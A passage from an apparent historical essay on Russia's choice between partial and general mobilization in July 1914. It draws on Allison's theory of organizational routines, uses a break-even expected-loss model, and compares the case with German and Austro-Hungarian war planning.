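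The harm to Russia would also have depended on where the German army went. The German war plan, which historians call the Schlieffen Plan, relied on Russia mobilizing slowly. Germany would at first defend its eastern border lightly and concentrate most of its army against France, hoping to win there before it faced a fully mobilized Russia. Danilov's estimate that he would have sixty days for his own offensive rested on the same expectation. On that assumption, Russian Poland was in no great danger in early August, and Russia had no pressing military need of its own to call up the northern armies on 30 July. A late start would have hurt France more, because France was counting on a Russian attack by the fifteenth day.

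Russia's generals could reasonably answer that a defeated France would leave them facing Germany alone. But German officers were less confident of a quick victory than their plan suggests. The historian Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg draws on, found that staff studies had judged the encirclement of the French army "absolutely unachievable". Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had predicted in 1905 that a war with France would be long and exhausting. The generals in St. Petersburg presumably did not know of these doubts, and had to assume that a few days might decide the war in the west.

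Frantz, however, noticed a gap in their argument. Damage to a general mobilization mattered only if Germany entered the war, and ordering a general mobilization made that much more likely. Dobrorolsky admitted that Russia still needed peace in 1914 because its army reforms were incomplete. He nevertheless thought a partial mobilization more dangerous than a general one, because he was convinced that Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted war. Frantz accepted that general mobilization would be a defensive precaution if this were true, but he considered it false and complained that Dobrorolsky had given no grounds for it. Frantz was hardly neutral about German intentions, but he was right that the military case depended on a political judgment that the staff was not especially qualified to make.

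The war minister, Sukhomlinov, seems to have been uneasy too. Lieven reports that he took a hard line in official meetings in July while making sure, through informal channels, that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. That weakness was a reason to keep Germany out of the war, even if doing so delayed mobilization, but Sazonov concluded that Russia had to be ready for Germany as soon as possible.

### Was the Period Preparatory to War a concealed mobilization?

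When Nicholas ordered the partial mobilization, the Period Preparatory to War had been in force for more than three days on the German frontier as well as the Austrian. The Berlin collection *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* gathered evidence about these preparations as early as 1919, and historians still disagree about whether they amounted to a concealed mobilization. The answer affects the case for a partial mobilization, because Germany would have judged the four-district order together with whatever Russia was doing elsewhere.

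Clark puts great weight on Russia's preparations, describing the measures that the government chose on 24 and 25 July as "highly likely (if not certain) to further escalate the crisis". Trachtenberg agrees and points to Russia's secrecy, arguing that the government could have taken the measures openly if it had thought them harmless. On 29 July Sazonov solemnly but falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations in the interest of peace, while in fact continuing them.

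Trachtenberg also quotes an often-cited Russian document of November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. It is weak evidence about July 1914. Nicholas approved the regulation on the Period Preparatory to War only in March 1913, so the document shows at most what some Russians had in mind before then. Nor does secrecy prove an intention to attack, since Austria-Hungary concealed its build-up in Galicia in 1912 and then did not go to war.

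According to Tarasov, Heywood and Menning found no units moving towards the border on 24 and 25 July, before the period began. This counts against the charge of concealed mobilization but does not rule out irregular steps over the next four days. The better evidence for those days is the regulation, which did not provide for a mass call-up.

On this evidence Russia did not secretly mobilize, but its preparations could still alarm the German staff. Each day of preparation could shorten the later mobilization, and Germany's plan depended on Russia needing more time to mobilize. On 28 July Moltke wrote that the military situation was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us". Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976 that the army authorities in Berlin had more and better information about the Russian preparations than the published diplomatic papers suggest. At least some of their alarm was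 therefore a response to real events, although attachés had also reported troop movements that did not take place.

Sazonov wanted to reassure Germany by leaving the Warsaw and Vilna districts out of the mobilization, but the army was making preparations in both. Bethmann Hollweg's warning of 29 July was about such preparations. To give the partial mobilization a fair chance, Russia would have had to stop these preparations on the German frontier, or at least offer to.

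### Whether Germany would have fought anyway

Fritz Fischer, the German historian who revived the case in the 1960s that his country was responsible for the war, thought that Russia's general mobilization was not fundamentally important because Germany would have gone to war without it. He believed that Germany's generals were eager to begin, and that its politicians held them back only so that Russia would mobilize first and look like the aggressor.

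Copeland reaches a similar conclusion by considering what each government wanted. As Jervis and colleagues summarize his reply, Germany preferred a continental war even to a successful local punishment of Serbia, because this was a good and perhaps final opportunity to fight before Russia grew too strong. France and Russia preferred the status quo or, failing that, a negotiated settlement, and mobilized only because they expected war within days. On this view, the exact order of the Russian and German mobilizations is a distraction. Schuker largely agrees, and thinks Germany's fear of Russia rested on a hypothetical future threat.

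Herwig also rejects the idea that the powers slid into war. He argues that a small group around the Kaiser chose war after full analysis, convinced that Germany's position would worsen with time. Bethmann Hollweg came close to confirming this in 1918, when he conceded that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive war. He said the military had thought Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914, but not two years later.

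Even against a Germany that wanted war, a partial mobilization could still have gained Russia time or a better diplomatic position. If Fischer is right that Bethmann Hollweg needed Russia to appear the aggressor, mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would have denied him the best pretext. He would have had to wait, accept mediation, or attack a country that had left the districts bordering Germany on a peace footing. Such an attack would have been harder to defend to the German public and to Britain, the two audiences that Fischer says mattered most to Bethmann Hollweg.

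Trachtenberg doubts that German policy was so fixed. He thinks Fischer neglected the Russian measures short of general mobilization, which made the German generals look more purely aggressive than they were. His main evidence comes from the night of 29–30 July. The German government had insisted on keeping the war local because it thought Russia was bluffing. Bethmann Hollweg changed course when he learned of the partial mobilization. At three in the morning he telegraphed Vienna, urging it to accept a negotiated solution and saying Germany would not let itself be "dragged by Vienna, wantonly and without regard to our advice" into a world war.

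If partial mobilization caused this change, it did what Sazonov had hoped for a few hours. The order left St. Petersburg only around midnight on the 29th, so the news that reached Bethmann Hollweg during that day was mostly of a decision and an intention. The prospect of partial mobilization seems to have affected German policy before any Russian reservist had received his notice.

But Bethmann Hollweg had another reason to change course. On the same day, Grey warned Germany that Britain would probably intervene in a continental war. *The First World War* treats this news as the great shock, because German and Austrian planning had assumed that Britain would stay out. The Russian and British news came too close together to say confidently how much each contributed. Someone who shares Fischer's view could read the telegram as an attempt to put Germany's peaceful intentions on record. Trachtenberg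 thinks Russia's measures pulled Bethmann Hollweg in two directions, persuading him that the danger was real but also strengthening the argument for fighting Russia now rather than later.

The general mobilization ended this uncertainty. *War accepted but unsought* (Bobroff, 2014) argues that the Russian government's reaction to the crisis turned a local Balkan war into a continental one. Copeland would answer that Germany had already left Russia with only war or surrender. But Russia gave up the partial mobilization before anyone could see how Germany would respond to it, which weakens this answer.

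### If the Tsar had kept to the partial order

If Nicholas had again refused Sazonov on the afternoon of 30 July and the army had gone on mobilizing only the four districts, Austria-Hungary would have had to respond first. Its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had said repeatedly that he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would enter the war. Until then he could stop or reroute his trains without much loss of time. Counting from the declaration of war on 28 July, the fifth day was 1 August.

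A continuing Russian mobilization would have pressed Conrad to send most of his army to Galicia instead of Serbia, as his plan for a war with Russia required. This would have helped Serbia, which was the purpose of the measure, but it would also have put two large armies on the same frontier, with the Russian one in some disorder. Leopold von Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, was already calling for Austria-Hungary and Germany to mobilize completely in reply. A complete Austro-Hungarian mobilization would have given Yanushkevich a new reason to ask for a general one in Russia, and Nicholas would probably have had to refuse his generals every day.

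Germany's response is the hardest to predict. Herwig points out that no treaty required any of the decisions for war. But on 29 July Moltke told Bethmann Hollweg that once Germany and Austria-Hungary mobilized, France would inevitably become involved. The chancellor therefore knew that joining Berchtold's response would probably mean a war on two fronts. He could have tried to restrain both Moltke and Vienna, as he was doing that night.

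Militarily, Germany could safely have waited a few days, because its plan in the west was in danger only if Russia's northern armies became ready sooner than expected. A partial mobilization would have used up trains and perhaps reservists that those armies needed, so the trouble Dobrorolsky feared would have helped Germany. This might have made Moltke more patient, or it might equally have tempted him to attack while Russia was in confusion, as Yanushkevich and Sazonov feared. Much would have depended on whether the German staff understood how closely the Russian districts relied on one another.

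A delay would have given British mediation more time. On 29 July Grey told the Germans that mediation could secure every possible satisfaction for Austria-Hungary. On the 31st he offered to put any reasonable German proposal to France and Russia, and to leave them to the consequences if they refused it. Luigi Albertini, a historian of the war's origins, thought this message had probably not even been drafted when news of the Russian general mobilization reached Berlin. If Nicholas had held out for another day, Bethmann Hollweg would have received the offer while he could still tell Vienna that Russia had not mobilized against Germany.

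It is still unclear what the powers would have agreed on. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build Austria-Hungary "a golden bridge", and that there must be a way to punish Serbia without infringing its sovereignty. At about the same time he told his ambassador in Paris to reject any pressure on Russia for moderation. He may have been negotiating sincerely or gaining time for the army, and only continued talks could have shown which. Vienna had gone to war to avoid the kind of compromise that mediation would have produced.

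Trachtenberg adds that the threat of a European war itself made governments interested in compromise, so military measures cannot be treated simply as an interruption of diplomacy that would otherwise have succeeded. He still largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization stopped the political process from running its course. A sustained partial mobilization would have kept up much of the pressure without forcing Germany to respond at once, so it had some chance of success. The size of that chance is a matter of judgment because it depends on what a few Germans and Austrians would have done in a situation they never faced.

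A properly prepared partial mobilization would probably have made more difference in St. Petersburg than in Berlin. The reform planned for the end of 1914 would have let each district mobilize by itself. If the staff had already finished it and written a timetable for assembling against Austria-Hungary, Yanushkevich and Danilov could have told Nicholas that the army would lose little by beginning with four districts. They might still have preferred a general mobilization, but they could not have described the partial one as a disaster. Nicholas, who resisted them even when they did describe it that way, would have found it easier to hold out against general mobilization.

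Even with a sound plan for partial mobilization, Sazonov might have changed his mind. The German warning on 29 July alarmed him because it concerned Russia's preparations in general, and a better timetable would not have changed that. On 30 July he argued mainly that war was inevitable, and used the military difficulty of partial mobilization to show why Russia could not risk being half ready. A sound plan would have removed only the second argument.

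A prepared plan for partial mobilization would not necessarily have reassured German officers. An improvised partial mobilization made it harder for Russia to turn against Germany later, but a well-prepared one would have left the northern armies able to mobilize quickly at any moment, so Moltke could have seen it as the first half of a general mobilization. If the staff had closed the gap north of Galicia by including part of the Warsaw district, as Sukhomlinov proposed in 1912, Russian units close to the German border would also have been calling up reservists. Better planning could have made partial mobilization safer for Russia, but persuading Berlin that Russia would go no further would have required diplomacy and probably a visible halt to preparations on the German frontier.

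## How having only one prepared plan narrows a government's choice

A government with only one prepared plan keeps the legal right to do something else, but it can have little real choice even with two orders ready to sign. Nicholas II wanted a partial mobilization on the evening of 29 July 1914, and he ordered one. But his general staff had prepared only general mobilization, and he and his ministers depended on that same staff to tell them the disadvantages of a partial one.

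### From peacetime planning to the decision

A government's choice begins to narrow in peacetime, when military staff decide which wars to prepare for. They cannot prepare for all of them, so they pick a few that seem likely or especially dangerous. By 1873, six years before Germany and Austria-Hungary became allies, Russian War Minister Dmitry Milyutin had a plan for fighting a possible coalition in Europe, according to 1914-1918-Online. Later planners continued to assume a coalition and never finished a plan for a war against Austria-Hungary alone.

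In a crisis, a government can quickly carry out only the options it has prepared. The telegraph office in St. Petersburg sent both the partial and the general mobilization orders, each within a few hours of the Tsar's decision. The difference between them would have appeared some days later, when full regiments needed trains, because the staff had a timetable only for general mobilization.

The government can still improvise, but improvising takes reservists, horses and railway lines that the prepared plan needs. Sukhomlinov warned the Tsar that after a partial mobilization "much time would be necessary" to restore normal conditions for any further one. Van Evera (1984) quotes the warning in *Cult of the Offensive*, an article on how a widespread belief that attacking had the advantage helped to cause the war. A leader who tries the milder measure first therefore risks having only a damaged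 version of the stronger one later. That risk is a reason to begin with the stronger measure, even if he would prefer not to use it at all.

Only the officers who wrote the plan can say how much disruption a change of plan would cause. The foreign ministry could not work out how many days Russia would lose, so Sazonov had to rely on the generals, whose accounts differed. Sukhomlinov spoke of a long delay, while Yanushkevich told Sazonov flatly that general mobilization "could not be put into operation" once a partial one had begun. The difference mattered to a government weighing a risk, yet nobody seems to have asked the two men which it was. Both may have been honest. Officers who have worked on one plan for years know many ways in which a substitute could fail, and they have had no reason to look for ways to make it succeed.

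Sazonov was badly placed to question them. The foreign ministry's record says he wanted the general mobilization to be as secret as possible, with no public announcement. According to Van Evera, Luigi Albertini thought that Sazonov did not know the call-up would appear on posters, and that the German ambassador stunned the ministry by arriving with one in his hand. Albertini had the story third-hand. If it is true, Sazonov argued for one form of mobilization and then another without knowing how reservists learned that they had to report.

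Finally, a deadline leaves a government no time to check its staff's claims. By 30 July Yanushkevich was telling Sazonov that Russia might lose the war before it had drawn its sword, but the deadline was partly imaginary. In a chapter of *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005), edited by Goertz and Levy, Jack Levy points out that Austria-Hungary could not begin invading Serbia until 12 August. Russia would even have gained from waiting, because the more deeply the Austro-Hungarian army was committed in the south, the harder it would have been to turn it to meet a Russian attack. Levy concludes that Russia could have delayed partial mobilization for several days without harming its interests in the Balkans.

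The danger of falling behind Germany was more real but also limited. Van Evera calculates that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first, because its opponents noticed most major secret measures within about eighteen hours and decided on a response in a day or two. A lead that short could matter to France but would hardly have decided whether Russia survived.

After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers spent most of a week comparing six kinds of response before he announced a naval blockade. According to Allison (1969) in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Kennedy later thought they would probably have chosen less prudently if the photographs had come a week later. The Russian ministers also had nearly a week, from 24 to 30 July, and could have asked on the first day how much a partial mobilization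 would disrupt a later general one. But Yanushkevich seems not to have passed on Dobrorolsky's warning, so the ministers spent most of that week pursuing partial mobilization without knowing the harm it could do.

### Allison's theory of organizational routines

Graham Allison's article contains the best-known theory of this problem. He observed that most analysts explain foreign policy as if a government were a single person choosing the best means to an end, and he proposed two other models. In one, policy results from bargaining among officials with different interests. In the other, the organizational process model, a government is a loose group of large organizations that mostly do what they have already learned to do.

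Allison uses three terms to describe what organizations have learned to do. A standard operating procedure is a rule for doing a recurring task. A program is a rehearsed cluster of these procedures that produces a particular action, such as fighting an enemy unit. A repertoire is an organization's list of programs for one type of activity, and it is always short. Leaders decide which program to start and where, but they cannot change it much when they need it. Allison compares this to American football. Eleven players cannot each do what they think best or wait for detailed instructions during the play, so they learn a set of moves beforehand and the quarterback only calls one of them.

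Allison concludes that existing routines "constitute the effective options open to government leaders". In Russia in 1914, he writes, the Tsar could choose only full mobilization or no mobilization.

Allison also thinks organizations seldom estimate the probabilities of different futures when they choose what to rehearse. They settle on a few standard scenarios and try to make everything else predictable through agreements with the people they deal with. For example, the United States Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its aircraft and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although it was more likely to have to support ground troops in limited wars such as Vietnam. The Russian staff's standard scenario was a war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia's military convention with France was the kind of agreement Allison has in mind, since it set out what each staff could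 expect of the other.

Allison would not have expected the crisis of 1912 to change Russian planning much either. He argues that organizations are likely to change markedly when money is plentiful, when it has long been short, or when they fail dramatically. Money was plentiful after 1912, but he adds that organizations usually spend a windfall on things they already wanted. The Great Programme paid for a larger army to fight the same war. Kokovtsov talked the Tsar out of Sukhomlinov's partial mobilization, so it was never tried and could not fail dramatically.

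Allison's image of the menu is too strict, however. Nicholas ordered a partial mobilization that was not on it, and four military districts received the order. They could probably have called up their men, even if the army could not easily have used them to fight. Allison does say that his propositions are only tendencies, which hold more in some cases than in others. He is less convincing when he writes that the Tsar would have realized he had chosen war if he had understood what general mobilization set in motion. According to Schilling's diary, Nicholas resisted for so long because he understood that general mobilization might bring on the war. He could not judge for himself how dangerous a partial mobilization would be.

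Levy's *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986) identified the Russian mobilization as the decisive act leading to the war. His later chapter describes the routine itself as one of two separate problems. Levy writes that a partial mobilization would have disrupted the railways, delayed an orderly general mobilization for months, and left Russia unable to help France immediately. Months seems a long delay, and its actual length must have depended on how far the partial mobilization had gone before the government changed course.

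The ministers also did not understand the mobilization routines, whether their own or their opponent's. In Levy's account, Sazonov thought of partial mobilization as an instrument he could control. He did not foresee that Austria-Hungary might respond with a general mobilization and so bring in Germany, and he did not know that partial mobilization would interfere with Russia's general mobilization. He also did not see that Austria-Hungary's rigid plans gave him time. A second schedule would have solved the railway problem, but to use that time Sazonov still needed someone to explain what the Austro-Hungarian army could and could not do before the middle of August.

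### Why staffs prefer certain plans

Allison explains why repertoires are short but says less about why they contain some plans and not others. Jack Snyder and Barry Posen, two American political scientists, looked for the answer in the interests and habits of military organizations.

By 1914 the European powers had all adopted offensive strategies, despite considerable evidence that defence had the greater advantage. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder argues that biases within military organizations encouraged offensive plans even where the motive was self-defence, and that this made war more likely. He devotes two chapters to Russia, one on bureaucratic politics and one on what he calls overcommitment. The compromise of 1912 fits both, since it gave Danilov and Alekseev an offensive each and required the army to start both before it had finished mobilizing. A staff that plans to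 attack on two fronts at once needs nearly everything from the first day, so it has little use for a partial mobilization that calls up half the army and then waits.

In a foreword summarized by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Posen argues that military organizations face more uncertainty than other government agencies and adopt doctrines to reduce it. He attributes this uncertainty partly to intervention by civilian officials and a lack of opportunities to practise realistically. Both were present in Russia when Sazonov, a civilian, asked the army to do something it had never practised.

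A staff that dislikes civilian intervention might avoid preparing plans that civilians could misuse. Van Evera suspects that this happened in Russia. He argues that if officers thought a partial mobilization too dangerous to carry out, they also had a motive not to plan one, because ministers would be more likely to order it if a plan existed. He acknowledges that there is little direct evidence, but cites suggestions that the officers exaggerated the difficulties to ministers, and refers readers to Dominic Lieven for another view. The reform planned for the end of 1914 counts against his suspicion, because officers who wanted to deny the government a partial mobilization would hardly have been working to make the districts independent of one another. Habit and lack of time explain the missing plan well enough without such a motive.

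A simpler explanation is that the staff was responding to a real threat. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, tests organization theory against balance-of-power theory, in which states shape their armies to meet outside dangers. Russia needed a plan for fighting Germany and Austria-Hungary together on balance-of-power grounds alone, so bias is not needed to explain why it had one. Organization theory is more useful for explaining why it had no other plan. Posen also asks how well a doctrine integrates military means with political aims. By that standard, the Russian plan did reasonably well for a war against both powers but badly for the crisis that Sazonov had to manage.

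### Reasons for keeping only one plan

A competent staff could still have good reasons to prepare a single plan. If revising the border guards' plan for one region could take two years, a second schedule for the whole army would have occupied officers who were already behind with Schedule 20. They would also have had to correct both schedules every time a regiment moved or a new railway line opened. If they neglected the second one, a government might rely on an outdated plan, which may be worse than having no second plan.

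Preparing a single plan can also make it more reliable. Allison concedes that standard routines do better on average than treating each case individually, given the same people and time, but they perform poorly in unusual cases. The Russian army rarely practised loading troops onto trains for the timetable it had, and dividing its few exercises between two timetables would have left it worse at both. An officer who thought war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary was by far the most likely case had good reason to concentrate on it.

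A single plan is also easier to keep secret. Military plans did leak, and before the crisis the French government had obtained a German military document about quiet preparations for mobilization. If a Russian plan for fighting Austria-Hungary alone had leaked to Paris, it would have been embarrassing. The plan would have kept the armies facing Germany at peace strength, although Russia had promised to attack Germany by the fifteenth day, and France might reasonably have asked why.

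Having no middle course might even help to keep the peace. Robert Jervis, introducing the debate in Jervis and colleagues, recalls the view of bargaining theorists such as Thomas Schelling that the danger of war makes states compromise. A government that can only do nothing or mobilize everything might frighten its opponents into caution, but only if they know in advance that it has no other option. Russia's own foreign minister did not know this, and he told Berlin on 28 July that Russia would mobilize four districts the next day.

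These arguments are strong for a staff preparing to fight, but weaker for one whose government may want to threaten without fighting. They also count mainly against writing a complete second schedule. With much less work, the staff could have estimated in peacetime how a partial mobilization would affect a general one ordered two, five or ten days later, and given the foreign minister the results. Sazonov would then have known roughly what he was risking before he proposed the measure, and could have asked for a better plan if he thought the risk too high.

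### Leaders' aims

Many historians think that routines explain rather little of what happened in 1914. Trachtenberg doubts the opposite view, which A. J. P. Taylor called "war by timetable". Herwig and his co-editor Richard Hamilton found that in each country a group of about five to ten people decided on war to save, maintain or enhance the power and prestige of their state. Routines cannot explain why Russia cared about Serbia, or why its ministers thought that Russia would lose its standing as a great power if it retreated again. Without those concerns, no one would have asked the staff for any mobilization.

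Levy came to a similar conclusion when he compared the leaders' interests with their mistakes in handling the crisis. He judged that war was already probable when Franz Ferdinand died, given the alliances and each government's interests and domestic problems. Leaders had a little room to manoeuvre, but it shrank as the crisis went on. Even Van Evera, who takes the mobilization plans seriously, calls the role of Russia's inflexible plans overblown. This is because he thinks Germany decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew about the general one.

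The objection is right about why Russia acted at all, but less convincing about the form the action took. Nicholas had the same aims on the evening of 29 July, when he chose partial mobilization, as on the following afternoon, when he gave it up. In between, his advisers persuaded him that war was coming and that partial mobilization would leave Russia unready for it. They could make the second argument only because the staff had prepared only a plan for general mobilization.

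Jervis writes that when he teaches the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's only rational choice is to refuse to cooperate although both would be better off cooperating, a student occasionally asks who put the players in that situation. Officers who had decided years earlier what to prepare helped put Nicholas in his. They had aims too, but nobody had asked them to think about a crisis like the one in July 1914.

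### A break-even calculation

A small model can separate the technical part of the generals' advice from the political part. Suppose that the Russian government has already decided to mobilize in some form and wants the smaller expected loss. It needs four quantities:

- W is the loss from a war with Germany for which Russia has mobilized in the normal way.
- D is the extra loss if general mobilization has to follow a partial one.
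- p is the chance of war with Germany after a partial mobilization.
- g is the chance of war with Germany after a general mobilization.

If the government begins with a partial mobilization and war comes anyway, it loses W and D together, so its expected loss is p(W + D). If it begins with a general mobilization, its expected loss is gW. Partial mobilization is better when

p(W + D) < gW

Dividing both sides by pW and subtracting 1 gives

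D/W < g/p − 1

The left side is the damage from switching plans as a share of the damage from the war. The right side depends only on how much more likely general mobilization makes the war. The thresholds below assume a 95% chance that general mobilization leads to war with Germany. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Chance of war after partial mobilization (p) | Partial mobilization is better if D is below |
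|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% of W |
| 0.70 | 36% of W |
| 0.80 | 19% of W |
| 0.90 | 6% of W |
| 0.95 | never better |

Two staff officers could agree completely about the railways, both setting W at 100 and D at 20, and still recommend different mobilizations only because they disagree about what the German government will do. If the first officer thinks Germany would fight after a partial mobilization with a probability of 0.70, his expected loss is 84 for partial mobilization and 95 for general, so he should recommend partial. If the second puts the probability at 0.90, his expected loss is 108 for partial mobilization and still 95 for general, so he should recommend general.

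General Yanushkevich later explained the decision by saying that he and his colleagues had known war was inevitable, against Germany as well as Austria-Hungary. In the model, this means that p equals 1, so no value of D, even zero, makes partial mobilization better. He needed the argument about railways only if war with Germany was not certain, and then it could not settle the matter without an estimate of how far p was below 1.

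Some evidence supported his view. In February 1914 the staff of the Kiev district had reported that Germany was getting its army and population used to the idea that conflict with Russia was inevitable. On 29 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the Russians that if they mobilized against Austria-Hungary, Germany would have to mobilize against them. Historians still disagree about how firmly Berlin meant this. But such evidence was for a foreign minister to weigh, and the generals had reached their conclusion before Jagow spoke.

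The same distinction helps explain why Sazonov persuaded the Tsar after the generals had failed. For days the generals told Nicholas that D was large, but he still preferred partial mobilization, perhaps because he thought Germany could be kept out of the war. On 30 July Sazonov told him that war was inevitable. That raised p, and at a high p even a modest D was enough to rule out partial mobilization.

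With the same numbers and D at 20% of W, partial mobilization is the better choice as long as p is below about 0.79. If careful preparation had cut D to 5% of W, that limit would have risen to about 0.90. The better plan would therefore have changed the right decision only for a government whose estimate of p lay between those two figures. A government with a lower estimate should have chosen partial mobilization even with the bad plan, but preparation would still have reduced its losses if war came anyway.

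Van Evera's argument about the offensive affects both D and p in the model. Officers who believe attackers have a great advantage will expect heavy losses on a frontier that a bungled mobilization has left open, which makes D large. They will also expect Germany to strike early, which makes p large. He concludes that without this belief, a partial mobilization in the south would have been Russia's better option.

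The model treats war with Germany as equally damaging however it began, although Russia might have had firmer British support if Germany had attacked after a partial mobilization. It omits the benefit of helping Serbia and the harm of provoking Austria-Hungary through partial mobilization. D is fixed, although it would have grown with each day of partial mobilization. The model also omits who would have suffered the loss. The historian L. C. F. Turner writes that the French and Russian staffs knew the general outlines of the German plan to attack in the west first, so they could expect much of the damage from a late Russian mobilization to fall on France. Finally, p and D may not be independent, since German officers who saw the Russian railways in confusion might have become more willing to attack, or less worried about waiting.

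It also omits the option of delaying mobilization. If Levy is right that Russia could safely have waited several days, waiting might have had a smaller expected loss than either of the orders the staff drew up for the Tsar on 28 July.

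## Other single plans: Germany, Austria-Hungary and American nuclear war planning

Russia had only one prepared option in July 1914. Three other cases help test whether a second would have given Nicholas II a real choice. Germany also had a single plan by 1914, having dropped another the year before. Austria-Hungary had prepared for several different wars and kept an army in reserve for whichever front needed it. The United States adopted one nuclear war plan in 1960 and then spent about twenty years trying to add smaller options.

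### Germany without its eastern plan

Until 1913 the German general staff kept both the Schlieffen Plan for attacking France and the Great Eastern Deployment, a plan for sending its main force against Russia. Moltke, the chief of staff, cancelled the eastern plan that year. According to 1914-1918-online, this in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without fighting France first. The staff wrote new mobilization orders every spring, so keeping a second plan meant preparing a second set of timetables each year. Dropping the eastern plan was defensible, because the Franco-Russian alliance made a war in the east alone look unlikely.

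On 1 August 1914 a war against Russia alone briefly seemed possible. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, telegraphed about a conversation with Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary. According to the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), Lichnowsky thought Grey was offering to keep Britain neutral and to guarantee French neutrality if Germany attacked only Russia. Lichnowsky had misunderstood, but Kaiser Wilhelm II was delighted and called in Moltke.

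According to the popular history site HistoryNet, the Kaiser said that Germany would simply march its whole army east. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". Without preparation, he said, the army would arrive as a mob of armed men with no supplies. He added that the existing arrangements had taken a year to complete and that nobody could change them now. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he also objected that the French could then attack Germany from behind. Much of this dialogue comes from Moltke's recollections, so the exact words are uncertain.

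Wilhelm could still delay the attack in the west. He insisted that German troops stay out of Luxembourg until he had heard from King George V, whose telegram cleared up the misunderstanding. "Now you can do what you want," he then told Moltke. Three evenings earlier, Nicholas had stopped a general mobilization with a telephone call. Both rulers found it easier to delay the prepared plan than to replace it with a workable alternative.

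Moltke may have exaggerated the technical difficulty of redeploying the army to the east. General Staabs, who ran the staff's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that it could have been done. Chicago Boyz notes that nobody consulted him on 1 August. But Staabs had his railways' reputation to defend, and he had years to work out a solution that the staff would have needed within hours. His book is better evidence that Germany could have managed some eastern deployment than that it could have started one that night.

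Even an up-to-date eastern plan would not have answered Moltke's other objection, because the British guarantee did not exist and France was Russia's ally. The plan would have been more useful two or three days earlier, when Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, could have answered Russia's mobilization by deploying against Russia and leaving France to decide whether to attack first. With only the western plan, he could not mobilize against Russia without invading Belgium and France. Wilhelm's order suggests that he did not know, or had not grasped, that his staff had given up the eastern plan in 1913.

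### Austria-Hungary's reserve group

Austria-Hungary had several possible enemies, and its staff planned for most of them. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (2016) lists plans for war with Italy (Case I), Russia (Case R), Serbia (Case B, for the Balkans), and Russia and Serbia together (Case R+B). The staff added plans against Montenegro and Romania in 1913 and 1914. Austria-Hungary could not afford a separate army for each war, so it divided its army into three groups that could be combined in different ways.

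| Group | Infantry divisions | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Group Balkan (Fifth and Sixth Armies) | 8 | The Balkans |
| A-Group (First, Third and Fourth Armies) | 28½ | Russia or Italy |
| B-Group (Second Army) | 12 | Serbia or Russia |

The division counts come from *Moltke-Conrad* (Stone 1966), a study of relations between the German and Austro-Hungarian staffs. In a war with Serbia alone, B-Group would go south and make an offensive possible. If Russia joined the war, B-Group would go to Galicia with A-Group. Russia's planners had also kept a smaller force uncommitted, holding four corps at Brest until they knew how strong the Germans were.

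For the arrangement to work, Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had to learn by 1 August, the fifth day of mobilization, whether Russia would fight. In a report to Emperor Francis Joseph on 2 April 1914, he had given the fifth day as the best deadline for turning B-Group north and the sixteenth day, which fell on 12 August, as the latest. Rauchensteiner quotes the report in *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy, 1914–1918* (2014).

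Vienna started with Case B, mobilizing eight of its sixteen corps, including one from Graz that belonged to A-Group. Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilization on 31 July, the day after Russia. Conrad therefore knew, a day before his preferred deadline, that he probably faced both enemies. Moltke, Bethmann Hollweg and the German foreign secretary all urged him to treat the Balkans as a secondary theatre, and the Kaiser sent a telegram as well.

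Conrad sent the Second Army south anyway. Colonel Johann Straub, the head of his railway office, had told him that the railways could not cope with a sudden change of direction, which would split units and send one regiment of a brigade to Serbia and the other towards Galicia. Straub added that the troops would reach Galicia on time even if they went by way of the Balkans. Conrad then gave the Balkan trains priority wherever the two movements conflicted. Rauchensteiner describes one corps travelling from Prague to the Balkans while another went from Innsbruck to Galicia.

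On 5 August Conrad ordered the Second Army north after all. A-Group needed the railways first, so the Second Army's trains were not due to start until 18 August. The army had too little time in the south to affect the campaign against Serbia, and it reached Galicia too late for the opening battles. Russia won the Battle of Lemberg, fought from 28 August to 11 September, and overran much of Galicia. Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia also failed. The Second Army might not have changed either result, since Conrad's staff had expected the Russians to outnumber their forces by as much as two to one. But for several weeks it was of little use on either front.

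### Was it really too late to turn the trains?

Straub's advice was questionable. According to Rauchensteiner, 31 trains left for the Balkans on 30 July and 42 the next day, carrying the equivalent of about four divisions. Stone gives a lower figure of about 15,000 men, mostly headquarters troops. On either count, most of B-Group's twelve divisions had not yet left. Rauchensteiner accepts that turning back regiments already on their way would have hurt morale, because crowds had just seen them off with flowers and brass bands, but he thinks the staff could have halted and redirected trains.

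In 1964 General Béla von Lengyel made a stronger case, which Stone finds unanswerable. A-Group's men would not start boarding trains for Galicia before 7 August. B-Group had begun mobilizing several days before A-Group, so its units could have used the empty lines to Galicia in the first week of August. The railway section had also confirmed the arrangements for switching B-Group as recently as December 1913. The files contain a sketch for moving B-Group to Galicia, dated 2 August and apparently by a railway officer, but Stone found no sign that anyone considered it.

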